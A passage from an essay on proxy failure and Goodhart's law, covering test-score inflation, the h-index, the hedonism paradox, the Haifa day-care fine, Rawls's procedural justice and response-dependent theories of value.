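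Scores on a low-stakes test can also mislead. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading on NAEP did eventually rise, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But over the same period, the share of pupils left out of the average because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent, which could have raised the average without anyone reading better. Wise set out to estimate the effect by using the excluded pupils' results on KIRIS, the test whose score inflation NAEP had exposed a few years earlier. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the gain held up under this kind of check.

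RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* raised doubts about Texas's score gains like those about Kentucky's. The researchers first noticed an odd relationship between the state test and some tests that RAND had given in a small group of schools, then compared the state's results with NAEP. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) recommends that test developers plan from the start for the use of scores in judging schools, and for the distortions this use can cause. Developers have sometimes checked first that a score is a sound measure of a pupil and left its use in judging schools for others to worry about.

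### The h-index and scientific reputation

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 as a single number for a scientist's published work. It is the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. Someone with 30 papers cited at least 30 times each, but not 31 cited at least 31 times each, has an h-index of 30. Universities and funders use it to help decide whom to hire, promote and support.

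In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared the h-index with awards such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) by h-index and by number of awards. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Across all four fields and two citation databases, the average fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

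The decline coincided with a change in authorship. The highly cited physicists had an average of 78 co-authors per paper in 1994 and 952 in 2019, because large collaborations list every member on every paper and each member gets full credit for the citations. Koltun and Hafner also tested a variant, h-frac, which first divides each paper's citations by its number of authors. Suppose one physicist belongs to a collaboration of 1,000 people that has published 100 papers, each cited 200 times, and another has written 40 papers with one colleague, each cited 100 times. Their h-indices are 100 and 40. Their h-frac scores are 0 and 40, because the first physicist's share of each paper is less than one citation. The average correlation between h-frac and awards rose slightly, from 0.28 in 1989 to 0.32 in 2019.

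The h-index became less informative after institutions adopted it, which is consistent with Goodhart's law, but the study does not establish the cause. Particle physicists work in groups of thousands because their experiments need that many people, and they would probably have done so without the h-index. Giant collaborations don't fully explain the decline, because the h-index still became much less informative when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors. Some of the added co-authors may have wanted credit without doing the work, but the data cannot distinguish them from those who contributed.

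The study also doesn't show whether science got worse, because it compares citation measures with awards, which are themselves a proxy for good research and are often given decades late. It covers only highly cited scientists, and one would expect any citation measure to distinguish less well among them, as with the scores of the top applicants in the hiring example. H-frac also has an advantage because hardly anyone's job has depended on it. If universities began to promote people by h-frac, senior scientists would have a reason to leave junior colleagues off their papers.

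Later evidence on the h-index is mixed. *Analysis of h-index for research awards* (2023) applied an h-index to single papers instead of people, and tested which index would best have picked out 46 papers that later won awards. The h-index placed 29 of them in the top 5 per cent, more than a plain count of citations did, although the plain count was better in a paper's first five years. This supports using the h-index to recognise influential papers in hindsight, but it doesn't justify using it for authors, because an author's h-index is vulnerable to people who add their names to a great many papers. *How good is the h-index?* (2025) found 22 authors with more than 200 papers each in the first half of 2024, or more than one a day.

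### What numbers protect people from

These studies compare a measure with a good, or with another measure, but not with the judgement people would use instead, which may be worse. Scott gives an example in *Seeing Like a State*, despite his doubts about official simplification. A lord whose tenants owed a fixed number of bushels of grain could raise their rent by about 25 per cent by insisting on heaped bushels instead of level ones. A standard measure would have protected the tenants by leaving the lord nothing to interpret.

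Local knowledge is often held by whoever is in charge locally, and local elites also kept their measures obscure so that the state could not see what there was to tax. The economist Brad DeLong discussed this in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), his reply to Scott. He argued that a state may use its knowledge of villages to do terrible things to them, but that it needs this knowledge to protect the villagers from bandits or powerful neighbours.

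Porter says in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* that when officials have to follow a numerical rule, nobody can get special treatment, and this "enforces a kind of equality". Such rules can also distance officials from the people they judge and make them indifferent. Porter has written about early twentieth-century middle-class philanthropists who used statistics to learn about people they often did not care to know as persons. A head of department who promotes by publication count may be just as remote from the staff, but cannot quietly promote a friend who has published nothing.

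Outsiders can also use numbers to question experts. *U.S. News* accused the boycotting law schools of trying to evade accountability, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*. The magazine had an obvious interest in saying so, but someone about to borrow heavily for a law degree does need more information than the school's own brochure provides. This is a better argument for publishing the figures than for ranking the schools. An applicant who can see how many graduates found jobs, what kind of jobs they found and how much aid the school gave can decide which of these matters most. A ranking makes that decision for everyone in advance, and the choice of formula involves a lot of discretion, as *U.S. News* showed when it more than halved the weight of the LSAT.

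A measure can expose failure without affecting any decisions, but it can prevent favouritism only if it limits the choices of the people who would otherwise decide. NAEP results could be used to expose the inflated scores in Kentucky, and they were probably more trustworthy because they did not affect school budgets. A university that wants to stop professors from promoting their friends has to let something like the publication record affect promotions, which gives staff a reason to chase publications.

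## Goods that are damaged by being assessed or used as means

Even an accurate measure can damage goods that depend on why people pursue them, or on what people focus on while they do so. Publications are an imperfect measure of research, but suppose the university found a perfect one, which nobody could inflate and which left nothing out. Proxy failure could not occur, because staff who chased the measure would be chasing good research itself. But a historian who used to read old letters out of curiosity might start to wonder how much each discovery would add to her score, and lose some of her pleasure in the work.

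### The paradox of hedonism

Pleasure is the best-known example. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined the view that people should seek the greatest pleasure for themselves. He described what he called its fundamental paradox, that a desire for pleasure defeats its own aim when it becomes too dominant. Sidgwick thought this hardly mattered for passive pleasures of the senses but did matter for active ones. A hunter who keeps his mind on his own enjoyment never quite gets caught up in the chase, and study gives its full pleasure only to people whose curiosity makes them forget themselves.

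The hunter is aiming at pleasure itself, and he may judge correctly how much of it he is getting, so Davies's advice to target the thing one cares about, and not something related to it, does not help him. His problem also does not fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the states that people can reach do not depend on what they are trying to maximise, because he could have a more enjoyable afternoon if he were trying to catch a fox instead.

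People who pursue happiness can also suffer from proxy failure. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, give three reasons why the pursuit might fail. One is that people have mistaken ideas about what will make them happy. They may chase a higher income, for example, without realising how quickly they will get used to it. Income is then a poor proxy, and better information would help. The other two reasons apply even to people who know exactly what makes them happy. Someone who goes to a concert to become happy is no longer going mainly for the music. She is also likely to keep checking whether the concert is making her happy, which distracts her from it and leads her to compare how she feels with how she had hoped to feel.

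### States that are by-products

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster developed a more general version of the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argued that some states are essentially by-products, which come about only as side effects of actions taken for other reasons. Trying to forget an insult keeps it in mind, and trying to be spontaneous prevents spontaneity. An insomniac who hears that sleep comes to people who stop trying may pretend to give up, but is then still trying to sleep.

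This claim is stronger than Sidgwick's, which was only that people can want pleasure too much, but it still leaves room for indirect methods, such as taking a sleeping pill. The problem also differs from proxy failure, in which people at least get the proxy, as the residents of Hanoi did when they produced rat tails. The insomniac gets nothing by trying to sleep, and a more accurate measure of sleep would not help him do it.

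Elster also applied the idea to politics. Alexis de Tocqueville had praised juries mainly for what they taught jurors, and was unsure whether they served the people whose cases they decided. Elster objected that this could not be the main reason for having juries. Jurors learn from a trial because they take it seriously, and they take it seriously because they believe the point is to reach the right verdict. If a government openly kept juries only to educate jurors, they would have less reason to pay attention. A researcher could still measure what jurors had learned without undermining that learning, as long as everyone in the courtroom cared about the case.

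### Chess for candy

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines trying to teach chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but badly wants candy. He offers the child candy for playing once a week and more for winning, and promises to play at a level that makes winning difficult but possible. While the child plays only for candy, she has no reason not to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes she will eventually find other reasons to play, in the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for. If she cheats once she is playing for those reasons, she will be defeating herself.

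Candy is what MacIntyre calls an external good. Like money and status, people can get it in many ways, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. The goods internal to chess are available only to people who play chess or something very like it. MacIntyre adds that people can recognise these goods only by playing, so someone who hasn't played is not competent to judge them.

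A child who cheats at chess causes proxy failure, because her wins no longer measure how well she plays. If the adult watches the board so closely that she cannot cheat, her wins accurately measure her skill, and she may become very skilful. But she could still miss much of what the adult hoped to give her, and she would drop chess at once for a game that earned her more candy.

MacIntyre's story gives some reason for hope about rewards, however, because the candy gets the child to play chess in the first place. MacIntyre also accepts that practices such as chess and science need institutions, which have to raise money and hand out posts. So using external goods need not crowd out internal ones. In a 1973 experiment, children who had received a reward for drawing were later less interested in it, but they had already liked drawing, whereas the child in MacIntyre's story starts with no interest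 in chess for the candy to displace.

### Keeping an eye on one's own enjoyment

Schooler and colleagues tested the effects of monitoring happiness by playing people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, a discordant piece that they expected listeners to find hard to classify as pleasant or unpleasant. One group simply listened, a second tried to feel as happy as possible, a third recorded their happiness from moment to moment on a sliding scale, and a fourth did both. Everyone reported their mood before and after the music, on numerical scales and by adjusting a drawing of a face from a frown to a smile. The people who had recorded their happiness reported less happiness afterwards on both measures. Trying to be happy lowered reported mood mainly on the numerical scales.

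Schooler and colleagues called the results preliminary and pointed out another explanation. The people with the sliding scale may have been no less happy than the others but more aware of how they felt, while those who had only listened assumed the music must have made them happier. In that case, the monitoring made people's reports of their happiness more accurate without reducing the happiness itself.

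The choice of music may matter too. In *Trying to be happier really can work* (2013), Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon reported that people who listened to a cheerful piece by Aaron Copland felt better if they were also trying to feel happier. Perhaps trying to feel happier backfires mainly when there is little to be happy about.

Schooler and colleagues also asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve in 1999, and later asked how the evening had gone. Eighty-three per cent were disappointed. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by an average of 2.43 points among people who had planned a big party, 1.57 among those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 among those who had planned none.

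This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with high hopes can be disappointed and still enjoy the evening more than people who expected less. For each extra point of enjoyment that people expected, the gap between expected and actual enjoyment grew by 0.82 points, so actual enjoyment still rose by about 0.18 points. The result for preparation is harder to dismiss. Among people with the same expectations and the same planned spending, those who meant to spend more time preparing enjoyed the evening less. But this may be because they were hosting and were tired by midnight.

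### Counting shapes, steps and pages

Keeping count of an activity might also make it less enjoyable, even if nobody offers a reward. In one of six experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016), 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who saw a running count of their finished shapes coloured more than the others (8.7 against 6.9), but used fewer colours and drew less creatively, according to independent coders. They also enjoyed it somewhat less (4.63 out of 7 against 5.13), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

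The students may have made duller drawings only because they were hurrying and neglected what the counter did not measure. The loss of enjoyment seems to need another explanation. In a second experiment, students wore pedometers for a day. The 50 who had chosen to wear one and could see their steps enjoyed walking less (4.82) than the 41 whose pedometers were taped shut (5.33). Extra walking does not explain the difference, because people who took more steps did not enjoy walking any less. Converted from the logarithms that Etkin reports, the step counts come to roughly 2,900 for a typical student who could see the count and 1,100 for one who could not. Both figures are oddly low for a day and the gap is very large, so some students may have left the taped pedometers in a bag, although nearly all said that they had worn them.

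Etkin's explanation is that counting makes an enjoyable activity feel like work. In a third experiment, students read an extract from a book for eight minutes. When the researchers said nothing about reading beforehand, a page count reduced the students' enjoyment from 5.97 to 5.19. When the researchers first described reading as useful and educational, the count made no significant difference. The effect may therefore be limited to things people do for fun.

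The effect also seemed to continue after the page count was removed. In another experiment, people who had seen the count read 3.75 pages in the two minutes after Etkin removed it, while those who had never seen it read 4.20. In the last experiment, with 66 students, only 27 per cent of those who had been able to check a page count wanted to keep reading, against 48 per cent of the rest. Etkin reports this difference as statistically significant. But the percentages correspond to 9 of 33 students and 16 of 33, and a standard test gives a probability of about 8 per cent that chance alone would produce so large a gap, above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

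Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments directly. They covered at most one day, so they provide little evidence about people who have worn a step counter for years. Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, found that quantification increases motivation in several areas of life. This is compatible with Etkin's results, since most of the people who saw a count did more. But people may not foresee that counting can make an activity less enjoyable. When Etkin let 104 people choose whether to have their steps counted, 88 per cent said yes, and the group as a whole expected counting to make walking more enjoyable.

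### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Most people want to be happy, and wanting it is probably not enough to make them unhappy. Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* that earlier research had combined two traits: aspiring to happiness, which means regarding it as a very important goal, and concern about happiness, which is a tendency to judge how happy one is. According to DailyGood's *How to Stop Overthinking Your Happiness*, people high in concern agree, for example, that they are concerned about their happiness even when they feel happy.

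In samples totalling 1,815 people, concern about happiness was associated with lower well-being, both at the time and later, but aspiration was not. Diaries showed that when something good happened, people high in concern were more likely to feel bad about how they felt, for instance disappointed at not enjoying a party more, which partly explained their lower well-being. Zerwas and colleagues checked that the link was not just due to a general tendency to worry, or to concerned people having less intense good experiences. It remains possible that unhappy people become concerned about their happiness because they have reason to be.

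These results suggest a narrower version of Sidgwick's paradox, in which people can want happiness very much without making it harder to attain. On Zerwas and colleagues' account, people can even compare how they feel with how they want to feel without harm, provided they don't then criticize themselves for the difference. A measure of happiness would do the most damage to people who judge themselves by every reading.

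### A fine in Haifa

Incentives can also change people's reasons for doing something. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how many parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were ten minutes late or more, and they dropped it twelve weeks later. The monthly fee was about $380.

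Before the fine, each of the six centres had an average of 8.0 late arrivals a week. The average rose to 16.4 with the fine and was 18.7 in the four weeks after the fine ended. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. According to the first, parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared something drastic, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the centre would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed, so they went on being late. On this account, the parents acted out of self-interest throughout, and the fine did not destroy any goodwill.

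According to the second explanation, parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a kindness that they shouldn't exploit. The fine turned her extra time into a service that they could buy as often as they liked. If so, the incentive damaged a good, the parents' consideration for the teacher. To explain why lateness stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that once people treat something as a commodity, they go on doing so even when it is free. They concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation. In support of the second, they cite another of their experiments, in which people promised a tiny payment for each correct answer in an IQ test did worse than people promised nothing for correct answers.

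Neither explanation involves proxy failure, because the centres wanted parents to be punctual and could count exactly how many were late. They had commonly written down the names of late parents before the study began, so the counting was not new.

Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, questioned the accuracy of the records, objecting that nobody had checked the research assistants' figures and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers (quoted by Econlib). Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reported a follow-up at ten centres, whose managers had agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The biggest increases came from families who had often been late already. If the fine increased lateness by relieving families of guilt, one might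 expect the more scrupulous families to change most, but frequently late families may have had the most use for extra time.

The same two researchers carried out the follow-up, and other evidence is mixed. When people in an online survey imagined themselves as parents at such a centre, they said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their original answers once it was lifted. Their answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but they do not suggest that a fine must displace better motives. A fine might even encourage good conduct for reasons other than its cost. *Fee vs Fine* cites research suggesting that people tend to follow rules, so some may obey a new rule even if breaking it carried no penalty.

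The broader idea that incentives can drive out other motives has some support. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a successful 2024 replication of one study of the effect. In Haifa, a much larger fine would presumably have made the parents arrive on time, but it might not have restored any consideration for the teachers.

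### Assessing from a distance

Sidgwick thought his paradox caused little practical difficulty, because people who see the danger can throw themselves into hunting or study and let the pleasure follow. The philosopher Peter Railton developed this reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Critics of consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, complain that someone who weighed the consequences of every kindness would be a cold friend. Railton answered that consequentialism can be a standard for judging a life without being a method for making decisions. His sophisticated consequentialist usually acts out of affection, habit or interest, but would live differently if she came to believe that her way of life failed the standard.

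Railton compares her to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think less about the result and more about the game. He becomes absorbed in tennis for its own sake and wins more often. He would have dropped the coach's advice if he hadn't played better, so winning still guides what he does, but he no longer thinks about it so much that it hurts his game.

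The experiments on enjoyment give this reply some support, because the researchers had to assess enjoyment too. Schooler and colleagues asked every listener how happy they were before and after the music. In the pedometer study, researchers assessed the enjoyment of the students with taped pedometers at the end of the day, and read their step counts without telling them. These experiments don't prove that asking afterwards is harmless, since both groups were asked. But any loss it caused left enough enjoyment for the researchers to detect a further loss among people who watched a number as they went along. Someone who wants to know whether walking makes her happy would therefore do better to ask herself once a month than at every corner, though even that may not help if she spends the month dreading the answer.

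Waiting longer between assessments does not protect every good. Suppose someone reviews his friendships each January and ends any that do less good than he could do with the time elsewhere. He is warm and attentive for the rest of the year, and one friend always passes. If she found out about the reviews, she might still feel that he had never really been her friend. Railton can reply that every friendship has conditions, since most people would leave a friend who turned cruel. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argued in 1995 that the content of the condition matters. Someone who leaves because a friend has become cruel is responding to what has happened between them, whereas the January reviewer would leave a good friendship for a better use of his time.

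This objection seems right, but it applies to the standard he uses, not to assessment itself. Two friends can ask themselves whether they are still good to each other without making the friendship a means to anything else. Likewise, a historian can ask whether she still finds her work absorbing, and change her subject if she does not.

It is harder for outsiders to make such assessments. The tennis player is distant from his own game only in that he does not think about winning while he plays. He knows tennis well and can tell whether he is playing better. The officials and admissions officers who rely on rankings and tests are distant because they often lack the experience that MacIntyre thinks a judge of internal goods needs. Someone who has never played chess can count a child's wins, but needs a chess player's help to tell whether she has begun to see what is beautiful in the game. Asking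 the child whether she loves chess is unreliable if the candy depends on her saying yes. The adult in MacIntyre's story could stop bringing candy and see whether she still wants to play.

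## Finding out what is good, and making it so

Under the rules of chess, checkmating her opponent is what makes the child the winner. Checkmate is also evidence of how well she plays, though weak evidence if she cheated or the adult let her win. A verdict on research, art or conduct might make something good, as checkmate makes her the winner, or it might be a judgement of whether it is good, like a judgement of her skill. What people stand to lose when someone corrupts the verdict depends partly on which kind of verdict it is.

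### Thermometers, definitions and verdicts

A thermometer gives evidence of how warm a room is. The room would be just as warm without it, and holding a match under the bulb raises the reading without heating the room. Anyone who distrusts the reading can check it against another thermometer. Publication counts, rat tails and test scores are evidence in the same sense, so people can ask how good the evidence is.

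In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, a view called operationalism. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with a beam of light are strictly two concepts, even when the measurements agree. Bridgman drew this lesson from Einstein, who had noticed that physicists described distant events as simultaneous without asking how anyone would check.

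If a department followed Bridgman and stipulated that "good research" means a large number of papers, the count could not misrepresent good research in that sense, but only the use of the words would have changed. Staff who wanted to find out things that were true and worth knowing would still want to, and would need another name for it. The contractors in Texarkana similarly defined successful teaching as a high score. That may have settled whether they had earned their fee, but redefining "learning" would not have helped a child who still could not read.

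A verdict is constitutive when it makes something so under a practice that people accept. For example, the chair's announcement closes the meeting, and the committee's vote makes someone the winner of the prize. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman, writing in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), notes that some rules make something the case without requiring or forbidding anything. He also describes a common view that social norms, such as shaking hands with a new acquaintance, exist because of what people do and think, but that their existence does not show that anyone truly ought to follow them.

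People can be wrong even about things that their own practices determine. On Berman's account, what officials and others do determines the fundamental norms of a legal system. Those norms, combined with, say, the wording of a statute, can determine further rules that nobody has noticed. A lawyer who works out such a rule makes a discovery, even though the law is entirely a human creation.

### Cakes, trials and bets

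The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If equal shares of a cake are fair, for example, one person can cut it and take the last piece, since the cutter will make the pieces equal to get as much as possible. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure that is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict a defendant only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence will always achieve that. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes Rawls's example of a series of fair bets, after which the distribution of cash is "fair, or at least not unfair, whatever this distribution is".

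Suppose ten friends with £100 each spend an evening betting on coin tosses, and one goes home with £700. Whether this is fair depends on whether everyone played willingly and whether anyone cheated, which nobody can tell from the final sums. Rawls added that a fair procedure makes the result fair only if people actually carry it out. A thief who took £600 from the others could not defend himself by pointing out that fair bets might have had the same result.

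Proxies can fail both in trials and in dividing a cake. A guilty verdict is wrong when a burglar confesses to break-ins he did not commit in return for a lighter sentence. Even letting the cutter choose last works only while he wants the largest piece he can get. If the person who chooses first has bribed him, he will make one piece much bigger than the rest.

Goodhart's law applies only where a measure can differ from the good it measures. The top score in the hiring example was partly error, but the result of a fair bet contains no error, because no separate standard determines what the result should be. A procedure that wholly constitutes a good therefore cannot be a bad proxy for it.

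People can still corrupt such a procedure by its own standard. Suppose a city has one flat to let and 200 applicants, and an official chooses the tenant by drawing a numbered ball from a bag. Beforehand, he puts his nephew's ball in a freezer so that he can find it by touch. Every applicant should have had a 1 in 200 chance, but 199 of them had none. Still, the draw has not picked the wrong person in the way that a court can convict the wrong person, because none of the other 199 can say that the flat was rightfully theirs. An appeal court can look for new evidence about who committed a crime, but no evidence could show who should have won the flat, so the city can only draw again.

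The applicants also need some way to tell whether a draw was fair. They look for witnesses, sealed bags and certificates, but these are only evidence of fairness, and a dishonest official can arrange them. Even a fair draw may give the flat to the applicant who needs it least. If the city's aim was to house the neediest, the lottery would be a terrible proxy for need, however honestly the official ran it.

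### When valuing makes things valuable

The philosopher Sharon Street extends Rawls's idea from fair shares to value in general. On her theory, a form of constructivism that Greif criticises, things are valuable ultimately because people value them. A person's value judgement is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. Neither value is a mistake, because neither organism has another value to check it against. But if the first organism eats a poisonous plant, it makes a mistake by its own standard, even if it never finds out.

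This allows proxy failure. If such organisms recognised safe plants by colour, a poisonous plant might evolve the same colour. Although survival is good for the organism because the organism values it, whether a plant is safe to eat does not depend on what the organism values.

Scrutiny is more complicated for someone whose values conflict. Greif gives the example of Joe, who wants a long and healthy life but also enjoys smoking. If Joe starts from health, he should give up smoking, and if he starts from smoking, he should give up on long-term health. Street says he should start from the value he holds most strongly. Greif objects that someone who started from the weaker value would still be valuing, only badly, so this rule cannot simply be part of what valuing is, as Street's theory requires. The rule is also awkward in cases of value capture, because a step counter that makes its owner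 care more and more about steps may thereby change what she has most reason to do.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. One can ask the same question about any value and the people who respond to it. A value is response-dependent if things have it because certain people would respond to them in a certain way under certain conditions. Being funny is plausibly response-dependent, since it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if nobody, however attentive, would ever find it amusing.

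For a value to depend on a response, the response has to explain the value, and it is not enough that the two always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* illustrates this with circles. A shape is circular if and only if a perfect judge of circularity, in perfect conditions, would believe that it is circular, but the judge only detects the circularity. Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018) therefore adds "and because" to its definition to require that the response explain the value.

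The best-known theory of this kind comes from David Lewis. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999, first published in 1989), he says that values are the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. To value something is to want to want it, and the ideal conditions include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. Mark Johnston contributed a paper to the same symposium, *Dispositional theories of value* (Johnston, 1989), and Campbell credits him with the term "response-dependence". Johnston applied the term to concepts, whereas Campbell also applies it to properties. Someone who has never been amused may be unable to grasp the concept of a funny joke, but whether people's amusement makes the joke funny is a further question. That question is the one that matters for whether changing people's responses can change what is good.

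These theories appeal to philosophers who want to explain value without adding anything mysterious to the world. Lewis's theory needs only facts about human psychology, and it explains why values tend to motivate us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who asks what wrong acts such as lying, hoarding, polluting and vandalising could have in common besides the fact that we frown on them.

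Lewis denied that our values could turn out to differ from what we are disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his claim that "no such possibility exists" and challenges it with the case of someone who cares a lot about having clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that tidiness has great value. Lewis has a partial answer, since this person may want a tidy house without wanting to want it. Svavarsdóttir concludes that he has not successfully defended his theory as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "value", though one could still propose it as an improvement on that meaning.

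Even if Lewis was right, people's everyday responses can be a poor guide to how they would respond under ideal conditions. Suppose a television company pays comedy writers according to how loudly the studio audience laughs, and the writers fill the seats with friends who will laugh at anything. The laughter gets louder, but the jokes are no funnier. This is ordinary proxy failure, even though funniness depends on people's responses. On Lewis's theory, only the responses people would have under ideal conditions are guaranteed to be right, and nobody can observe those directly.

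Whether research is good probably depends only partly on people's responses to it. A claim about the shape of a protein is true or false whatever chemists feel about it. But whether the shape was worth finding may depend on what people would care about if they understood the subject. If so, a funding scheme that changed what chemists care about might change which findings are worth having without changing which are true.

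Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, argues that emotions do not correspond to wrongness in the way such theories require. He recalls an incident in which Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, and a surviving monk expressed sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls. Others might feel anger or bitterness, and none of these emotions would be inappropriate. Koons infers that the emotions are different ways of responding to a wrong that does not depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that blame may consist of a range of emotions that vary with the circumstances. This reply accounts for the variety of emotions, but leaves open whether the act is wrong because people would blame the soldiers or the other way round.

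### A drug in the water supply

Koons has another objection, based on a worry that Lewis himself raised. Even under ideal conditions, we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else", and it seems wrong to say that they would then have been good.

Suppose someone puts a drug in the water supply and everyone starts to admire petty sleaze. If the drug only confuses people, Lewis's theory implies, as we would expect, that sleaze has not become good, because they are no longer judging it under ideal conditions. In the same way, the sky would not turn yellow if everyone put on yellow glasses. But a stronger drug might change what people are disposed to value under ideal conditions. They could know everything about sleaze, imagine it vividly and still want to want it.

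One answer, which philosophers call rigidifying, is that "good" refers to whatever we are now disposed to value, even when we are talking about a time when people will have different dispositions. On this view, sleaze is still worthless after the drug takes effect, and the people who admire it are wrong. The alternative is that what is good at any time is whatever people are disposed to value at that time, so sleaze becomes good when the drug changes their dispositions.

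Philosophers usually rigidify by referring to our *actual* responses, as opposed to those we might have had. This excludes the responses we would have on a drug that nobody ever takes. But if someone is going to put the drug in the water next year, next year's responses will be actual too, so excluding them also requires specifying a date.

One problem with letting value follow later responses is that nobody could then truly say the drug would leave people with worse values, only with different ones, which might even be easier to satisfy. Greif makes the related complaint that Street's theory gives us no way to evaluate our distant past and future selves.

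Many people would judge a changed life by the values they have now. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill, imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that would replace his existing attachments but raise his subjective well-being over his lifetime. Without the pill, he would have been very happy and gone on loving Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone who refuses such a pill seems to be rigidifying in this way, but the simpler explanation may be that Sam would lose Arneson's love, which is a reason to refuse whichever theory of value is true.

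Rigidifying has a different drawback, because it gives our present responses an authority they may not deserve. Imagine a society whose members do not care at all about what animals feel, even when they fully understand it. If they fix value by their present responses, any descendants who come to care will be mistaken by that standard. Rigidifying allows for improvements that come from learning more facts or imagining them better, since the ideal conditions already include these, but not for improvements in what people care about once they know the facts.

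The people who have drunk the water can rigidify too. They can fix "good" by their own responses and conclude that sleaze is good and that we were wrong about it, and nothing in the theory makes our version better than theirs. Koons notes that Lewis thought rigidifying seemed "more to hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it. In summarizing his theory, Lewis similarly admits that it does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that "it comes too close for comfort".

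It may also be unclear which present responses to fix. Koons argues that earlier moral beliefs shape everyone's dispositions. Even with full information and a vivid imagination, someone committed to animal rights would probably condemn painlessly killing animals for food, and someone without that commitment might not. Adding correct moral beliefs to the ideal conditions would make the theory circular, while removing all moral beliefs would leave responses too crude to settle much. If people's responses do not converge, a defender of the theory faces a choice that Egan (2012) describes in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. Either nothing is really a value, because nothing gets the right response from everybody, or different things are values for different people.

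A compromise is to let value follow changes that come from experience and argument but not those that come from drugs. This fits most people's intuitions, since it would count learning to love jazz as a discovery and exclude the drug in the water. But someone has to decide which kinds of change to trust. Koons reports an argument by Lillehammer about ideal conditions. If some conditions are better for judging value whatever anyone's responses are, then at least one normative fact is not response-dependent. If they are better only because of people's responses, we can ask what makes those responses trustworthy, and so on without end. We could stop the regress by rigidifying only our present views about how people should change their minds. That is less restrictive than rigidifying everything we value, but the people in the drugged city could do the same with their views.

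### Paying for admiration

*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces another theory back to the philosopher Franz Brentano in 1889. On this theory, something is valuable if it is a fitting object of a favourable attitude, such as admiration or desire. The theory concerns the response a thing merits, not the response it would in fact get, so the drug is no threat to it. Sleaze might not merit admiration even if everyone admired it. Bribes and threats do cause trouble for the theory because, unlike the drug, they give people a reason to change their responses.

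But the theory has to explain what makes an attitude fitting, and many of its defenders say an attitude is fitting if there are reasons to have it. Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is not valuable in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. It also arises in reverse. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson describe a rich friend who will stop being generous to you if he suspects you envy him. You have a good reason not to envy him, but his possessions are no less enviable.

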